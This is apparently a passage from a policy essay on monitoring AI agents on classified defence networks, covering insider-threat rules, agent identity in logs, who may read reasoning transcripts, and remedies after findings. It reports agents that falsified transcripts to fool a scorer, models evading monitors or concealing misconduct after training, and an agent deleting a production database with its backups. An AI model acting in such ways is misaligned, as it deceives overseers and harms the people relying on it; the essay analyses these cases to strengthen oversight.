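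Astra's evasion under instruction is closer to red-team work. In the DARPA trial, some of the planted employees got around the monitoring software, but this was not evidence that the real employees were disloyal. Such a test shows what a model can do when instructed. That ability matters even if the model would never use it unprompted, because the instruction might come from an attacker. But the test is not evidence that the model is inclined to evade its monitor.

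Some cases fit the human meaning. The agents that attacked Hugging Face expected a scorer to read their transcripts, so they developed ways to falsify them, though no one had told them to. This is about as close to an employee altering a log as anything researchers have observed.

Each kind of evasion needs a different remedy. A person who hides theft because he fears prison may stop stealing if he thinks he is more likely to be caught. More monitoring does not help when training has made a model's reasoning uninformative, and it makes the problem worse if the developer uses the monitor's verdicts in training. The remedy is to keep those verdicts out of training. If a model can evade a monitor only when instructed to, the developer can restrict who can instruct it and improve the monitor against that kind of evasion.

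OpenAI has begun to study whether models can control their reasoning to make it harder to monitor. It warns that if models could do this whenever they knew about the monitor, evaluations might overestimate how safe they are. A direct test would give a model the same tasks many times, truthfully telling it in some runs that a monitor will read its reasoning and in others that none will, and would measure misconduct by checking the model's work instead of counting alerts. Less misconduct in the monitored runs would be evidence of deterrence, while the same amount of misconduct with less of it revealed in the reasoning would be evidence of concealment. The telemarketing company managed a similar test on people only by misleading them, and an agency is unlikely to tell half its cleared staff that they are not being monitored.

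## Who may read an agent's record on a classified network and what a finding leads to

OpenAI and DeepMind have mostly monitored their own agents on their own machines, with staff who may read whatever the agents wrote. A defence agency that buys an agent is in a weaker position because it can't review a run properly without the developer, which has the model and the people who know how it normally reasons. The developer can't review the run properly alone either, because the agency has the secret documents and the cleared staff.

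According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks* (2026), the Pentagon announced deployment agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX on 1 May 2026, and added Oracle a few hours later. The agreements cover networks that handle secret data and the most highly classified systems, though some of the companies were still settling the details.

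### Whether an agent counts as a user

Executive Order 13587 applies to "all users of classified computer networks", including contractors and "others who operate or access" them. That wording alone could cover an AI agent, since an agent accesses the network. The documents that implement the order are narrower. In the versions published by the National Insider Threat Task Force, the policy defines both an insider and an employee as a "person", and the Minimum Standards define a cleared employee as a "person who has been granted access to classified information". An agency head may extend the policy to "any other category of person who acts for or on behalf of" the agency, which fits an agent's work but still requires a person. Directive 504 likewise defines user activity monitoring (UAM) as recording the activities of "an individual", according to the task force's bulletin.

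No rule seems to require an agency to monitor an AI agent as an insider. The unpublished 2016 version of Directive 504 may be an exception. According to the National Insider Threat Task Force, it has an annex on privileged users and privileged access. Programs can also hold privileged accounts, so the annex may cover some software, though its drafters probably did not have language models in mind.

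The rules probably apply to agents indirectly, through the people who use them. The policy defines an insider threat as the risk that an insider will use "her/his authorized access, wittingly or unwittingly" to do harm. If an employee's agent uses the employee's login to send a secret file to the wrong network, the employee's access has been used to do harm without the employee's knowledge. On this reading, an agency must already monitor what agents do with employees' credentials, but it records the employee as the insider.

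The Pentagon also runs an AI platform, GenAI.mil, on unclassified systems. According to an older Federal News Network article, *How monitoring user activity on unclassified networks can help protect classified networks*, no directive requires user activity monitoring (UAM) on unclassified government networks. An agent could therefore do a lot of ordinary defence work outside the mandatory monitoring.

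### Whose name goes in the log

Suppose an analyst at a military command asks an agent to summarise shipping through a particular port. Using the analyst's login, the agent opens 3,000 reports in four minutes, many of them on subjects the analyst has no reason to read. The log lists all 3,000 under the analyst's name. This might look to an insider-threat hub like a much faster version of Jack Teixeira's "deep dives". The log satisfies Directive 504 because every action is attributable to a specific user, but it wrongly identifies the analyst as the one who opened the reports.

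UAM software might not clear this up. The Task Force's bulletin describes UAM as collection "at the device level", which here means the analyst's computer. The software would record the analyst typing the request and the finished summary appearing on the screen. If the agent runs on a server elsewhere, it opens the reports there, with no keystrokes or screen to record. The document system's audit log would show the 3,000 openings, but only the agent's transcript would connect them to the request.

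Such a mistake could do real damage, because the agency can use the record as evidence against the person it names. The same confusion could also let an employee who had copied the reports on purpose blame the agent, much as Edward Snowden explained his copying as routine maintenance, and the hub might have no quick way to check.

Separate identities for agents would remove much of the confusion. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project to adapt existing identity standards for this purpose in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One such standard is OAuth, which many websites use to let one service act for a person on another. The person delegates part of their access to the agent, and the system issues a token, a digital pass that the agent presents with each request.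 If the token names both the agent and the person, the log can show which agent opened a report for an analyst, and for which task.

Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task. An identity for each task would be more useful to an investigator, because it would distinguish one run from a thousand others. It would also have to record the model version, since a fault in one run may be present in all of them. They also point out that an agent may combine documents that a person is allowed to read one by one into an answer that the person is not allowed to have. This problem is especially awkward on a classified network, and somebody has to decide how sensitive the combination is.

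Even a perfect log entry would not show who was at fault. The analyst might have asked for too much, a hidden instruction in one of the reports might have misled the agent, or the agent might have strayed from its task on its own. A reviewer needs the transcript to tell which of these happened.

### What the Pentagon's agreements provide

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is the most detailed public account of such a contract. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and checks around the model. It can run and update classifiers, programs that sort requests and responses into allowed and forbidden. Cleared OpenAI engineers work with the government, and cleared safety and alignment researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI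 has since confirmed that its part of the May announcement was this agreement, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies*.

The stated purpose of these classifiers, unlike that of OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, is to check that the government does not use the model for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions. They monitor the customer more than the agent, so a classifier that detects a forbidden use could easily miss an agent that uses a password it came across during a permitted one. OpenAI now monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools. The company could do the same on a classified network but has not said whether it does.

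The agreement also excludes the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, which would need a new agreement. The published terms therefore don't apply at the NSA, where Snowden worked, and probably don't apply at Nathan Laatsch's former workplace either.

Google appears to have kept less control. Its contract, signed in late April, gives the Pentagon access through a programming interface, though many details are unclear, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a report that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had tried to prevent the deal, wrote that Google cannot veto how the government uses the model, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune describes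 Google's terms as similar to those OpenAI and other suppliers accepted, but Axios describes them as reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's. It is hard to say which is right without seeing the contracts.

These reports all cover filters and permitted uses. None of the eight companies appears to have published terms on who keeps an agent's transcripts, who reads them or how quickly an alert must reach the agency. The Minimum Standards contain a model for such terms. When one agency uses a classified network that another runs, the two must sign an agreement on how the provider will identify suspicious behaviour and report it to the subscriber's insider-threat staff. This requirement doesn't apply to AI developers because they aren't agencies, but the Pentagon could write the same two terms into its contracts with them.

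### Who could read the reasoning

Developers of the leading closed models have usually given commercial customers a summary of the chain of thought and withheld the raw text. OpenAI's account of its contract does not specify whether the Pentagon receives the summary or the raw text. The difference matters for monitoring because another model normally writes the summary and may omit an important sentence. METR encountered this problem when the model summarising the Hugging Face transcripts failed to make clear that one agent's change was deceptive.

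An agency could avoid the problem by using a model whose weights it holds. Breaking Defense reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC the new suppliers include both open-source and proprietary ones. An agency that runs an open model on its own servers can save every word the model writes. But it must also supply the monitor, choose the threshold and recognise when the reasoning looks odd, which a developer might otherwise have done.

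With a closed model, someone from the developer has to read the record where it is kept, because it probably can't be sent to the developer. A transcript that quotes a secret report is itself secret, and no public document describes an arrangement for sending such transcripts back to a company's ordinary offices. Sending an updated classifier into the classified network should be easier, because OpenAI can do that without taking any secrets out, but the company then has to improve the classifier without seeing most of its mistakes.

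This leaves few possible reviewers. In January 2026, CISA suggested that insider-threat teams include analysts, lawyers, and staff from human resources, information security and physical security, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the guidance. Such a team could judge whether the port analyst had a reason to need 3,000 reports, but it might have nobody who could tell whether a strange passage of reasoning is typical of the model or a sign of something worse. OpenAI's cleared researchers could probably tell, but they would know much less about the mission, and a clearance alone would not give them access to a particular secret program.

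The Minimum Standards also restrict insider-threat records to insider-threat personnel who need them for their work. If an agency files agents' transcripts with those records, it may have to make the developer's researchers part of its program before they can read any. The researchers would then be insiders with access to a large collection of other people's secrets, and the agency would have to monitor them too.

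OpenAI doesn't explain what "in the loop" involves. It could mean that researchers read flagged transcripts every day, or only that the government can call them when something goes wrong. An agency that relied on the phrase without asking what it meant might find that nobody was reading the reasoning.

### The official guidance of 2026

In FedScoop, Gary Barlet cited a figure that 44 per cent of organisations have little or no visibility of their AI agents. It comes from a June 2026 bulletin by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which seems to have taken it from a survey the Ponemon Institute carried out for DTEX, a monitoring vendor that now offers to monitor AI as well.

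DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026) reports that Ponemon interviewed 8,750 IT and security practitioners in 354 organisations for the survey, over two months ending in September 2025. Every organisation had suffered at least one serious insider incident, so the sample may lean towards places with weak controls. The announcement also gives the 44 per cent figure for a different question, whether malicious use of AI agents will increase the risk of data theft, and describes the share with minimal or no visibility only as "nearly half". That share could also be 44 per cent, or somebody may have moved the figure from one question to the other.

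The figure describes what practitioners around the world thought nine months before the bulletin, not what DCSA found on classified networks. DTEX's commercial interest doesn't make the figure wrong, but a reader who saw it attributed only to a defence agency would probably give it too much weight. In the same survey, 19 per cent of organisations classified AI agents as equivalent to human insiders, which suggests that the comparison is more popular with people who sell monitoring than with those who would have to run it.

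CISA revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide in September 2026. According to SecureWorld, the new material on AI covers only its use to manipulate or deceive employees. SecureWorld's headline mentions machine identities, but the article's remarks about AI agents come from security executives whom SecureWorld asked for comment. One of them, Rex Booth of the identity company SailPoint, would extend the word "insider" to machine accounts and agents. SecureWorld describes the access-control material that Barlet pointed to as "physical-side fundamentals", and Infosecurity Magazine notes that CISA keeps the guide in its physical security section.

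NIST's concept paper deals with agents directly but consists mostly of questions. Booth and colleagues ask how agents can keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and intent, and how to tie each action to the human who authorised it. The forged commands in the Hugging Face transcripts make the first question look less theoretical than it did in February.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports over 600 formal responses to the paper. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has released a summary of them, but its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, which the page now uses in place of AI.) In IT Brew, David Soto of Trellix called the government's efforts on agents "barely starting", which seems fair for classified networks.

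### Transcripts full of other people's words

The people who use an agent have privacy to protect, even though the agent does not. An employee might ask an agent for help with a complaint to the inspector general and give it forty of a supervisor's emails. The transcript would then contain the draft complaint, the emails and the names of several colleagues. A monitor that looks for unusual collections of internal documents might well flag the run, and a reviewer in the hub would then read the complaint before the inspector general did.

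The order protects lawful whistleblowing and makes no exception for what employees type to an AI agent. The Minimum Standards also require agencies to consult their lawyers and civil liberties officials about the whole program and to let cleared officials check that it follows the rules. An agency could reduce the risk by having the monitor show reviewers only the agent's own actions at first, and by requiring a second person's approval before anyone opens the employee's messages. These limits would slow some reviews and make others less accurate, because the messages often contain the permission that explains what the agent did.

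If an agency gets this wrong, an employee would have to rely on the whistleblower statutes, because the order itself creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

One advantage of monitoring agents is that a developer can run an improved monitor over old transcripts, such as every one since January. On an agency's network, those transcripts include employees' drafts and questions, which would be read again for a purpose nobody had thought of when they were typed. The required banner announces monitoring for "lawful United States Government-authorized purposes". That wording may be broad enough to cover such a search, but it less clearly covers a software company's staff reading the results.

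Language added in March to OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon bans using OpenAI's system for "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring of U.S. persons or nationals." Read literally, this might stop the Pentagon from using an OpenAI model to read transcripts that contain its own employees' words. The ban concerns domestic surveillance and refers to existing law, so neither side probably meant it to cover insider-threat work. Still, an agency that wanted to use one OpenAI model to monitor another would do well to ask first whether the ban applies.

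### After a confirmed finding

A confirmed finding against a person can lead to a criminal, security or administrative proceeding, and the employee may lose a clearance, a job or, like Laatsch, his freedom. Because these consequences are serious, the agency has to investigate before it acts, and the suspect may keep working in the meantime. Removing a guilty employee ends that particular problem, and the agency doesn't have to consider whether everyone who went to the same school has the same motive.

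An agency can act against an agent on much weaker evidence than it would need against an employee, since a false accusation doesn't ruin anyone's career. The quickest remedy is to narrow the agent's permissions. IT Brew describes an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car businesses. In May, the agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted an entire production database with its backups. According to the chief executive, it had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone. A company can withdraw such a permission in minutes without knowing what the agent was thinking. But the model remains the same and may do something equally rash with the permissions it keeps.

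Retraining a model requires access to its weights, which only the developer has if the model is closed. The developer may not be able to take the transcript showing the fault off a classified network. Its cleared staff could instead build an unclassified imitation of the situation, with invented documents and the same incentive to misbehave, and check whether the model misbehaves there too. If it doesn't, the imitation may simply lack the detail that triggered the misconduct. Retraining can also teach a model to hide misconduct without stopping it, as OpenAI found when it penalised incriminating reasoning, so a fall in alerts after retraining would be weak evidence that the misconduct had stopped.

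Withdrawing the model stops every copy that the agency runs, but it may be slow. Fortune reports that after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms, the Pentagon gave the military and its contractors six months to stop using the company's products. That dispute was about permitted uses, and misconduct by a model would presumably get a faster response. Even so, a model can become deeply embedded in other systems. Claude was already part of Palantir's Maven toolkit on classified networks, and Breaking Defense reports that the NSA is apparently using Anthropic's newer Mythos model despite the ban. Michael defended the deals with several suppliers as a way to avoid depending on one. Those deals should also make it easier to switch off a faulty model, if the agency has tested the replacement on the same work.

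A fault in a model also concerns people outside the agency. If an agent on a secret network turns out to falsify its logs, secrecy could prevent the agency from warning the thousands of civilian customers who may be running the same model. The agency, in turn, may not hear about faults that the developer discovers elsewhere. A customer running models related to those that broke into Hugging Face would have wanted to know in late May, when a team at OpenAI first saw the warning signs. A contract could require each side to tell the other about the type of fault within a day, without sharing the documents involved.

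Nobody can prosecute a model, so an inquiry into serious harm will eventually turn to people. They might include the employee who gave the instruction, the administrator who granted the access and the developer who released the model. DTEX recommends that every agent have a named owner, limited access and logs that others can audit. An inquiry could then start with the owner. But revoking the owner's clearance would be unfair if only the developer could have found the fault, because it appeared in reasoning the owner was not allowed to read.
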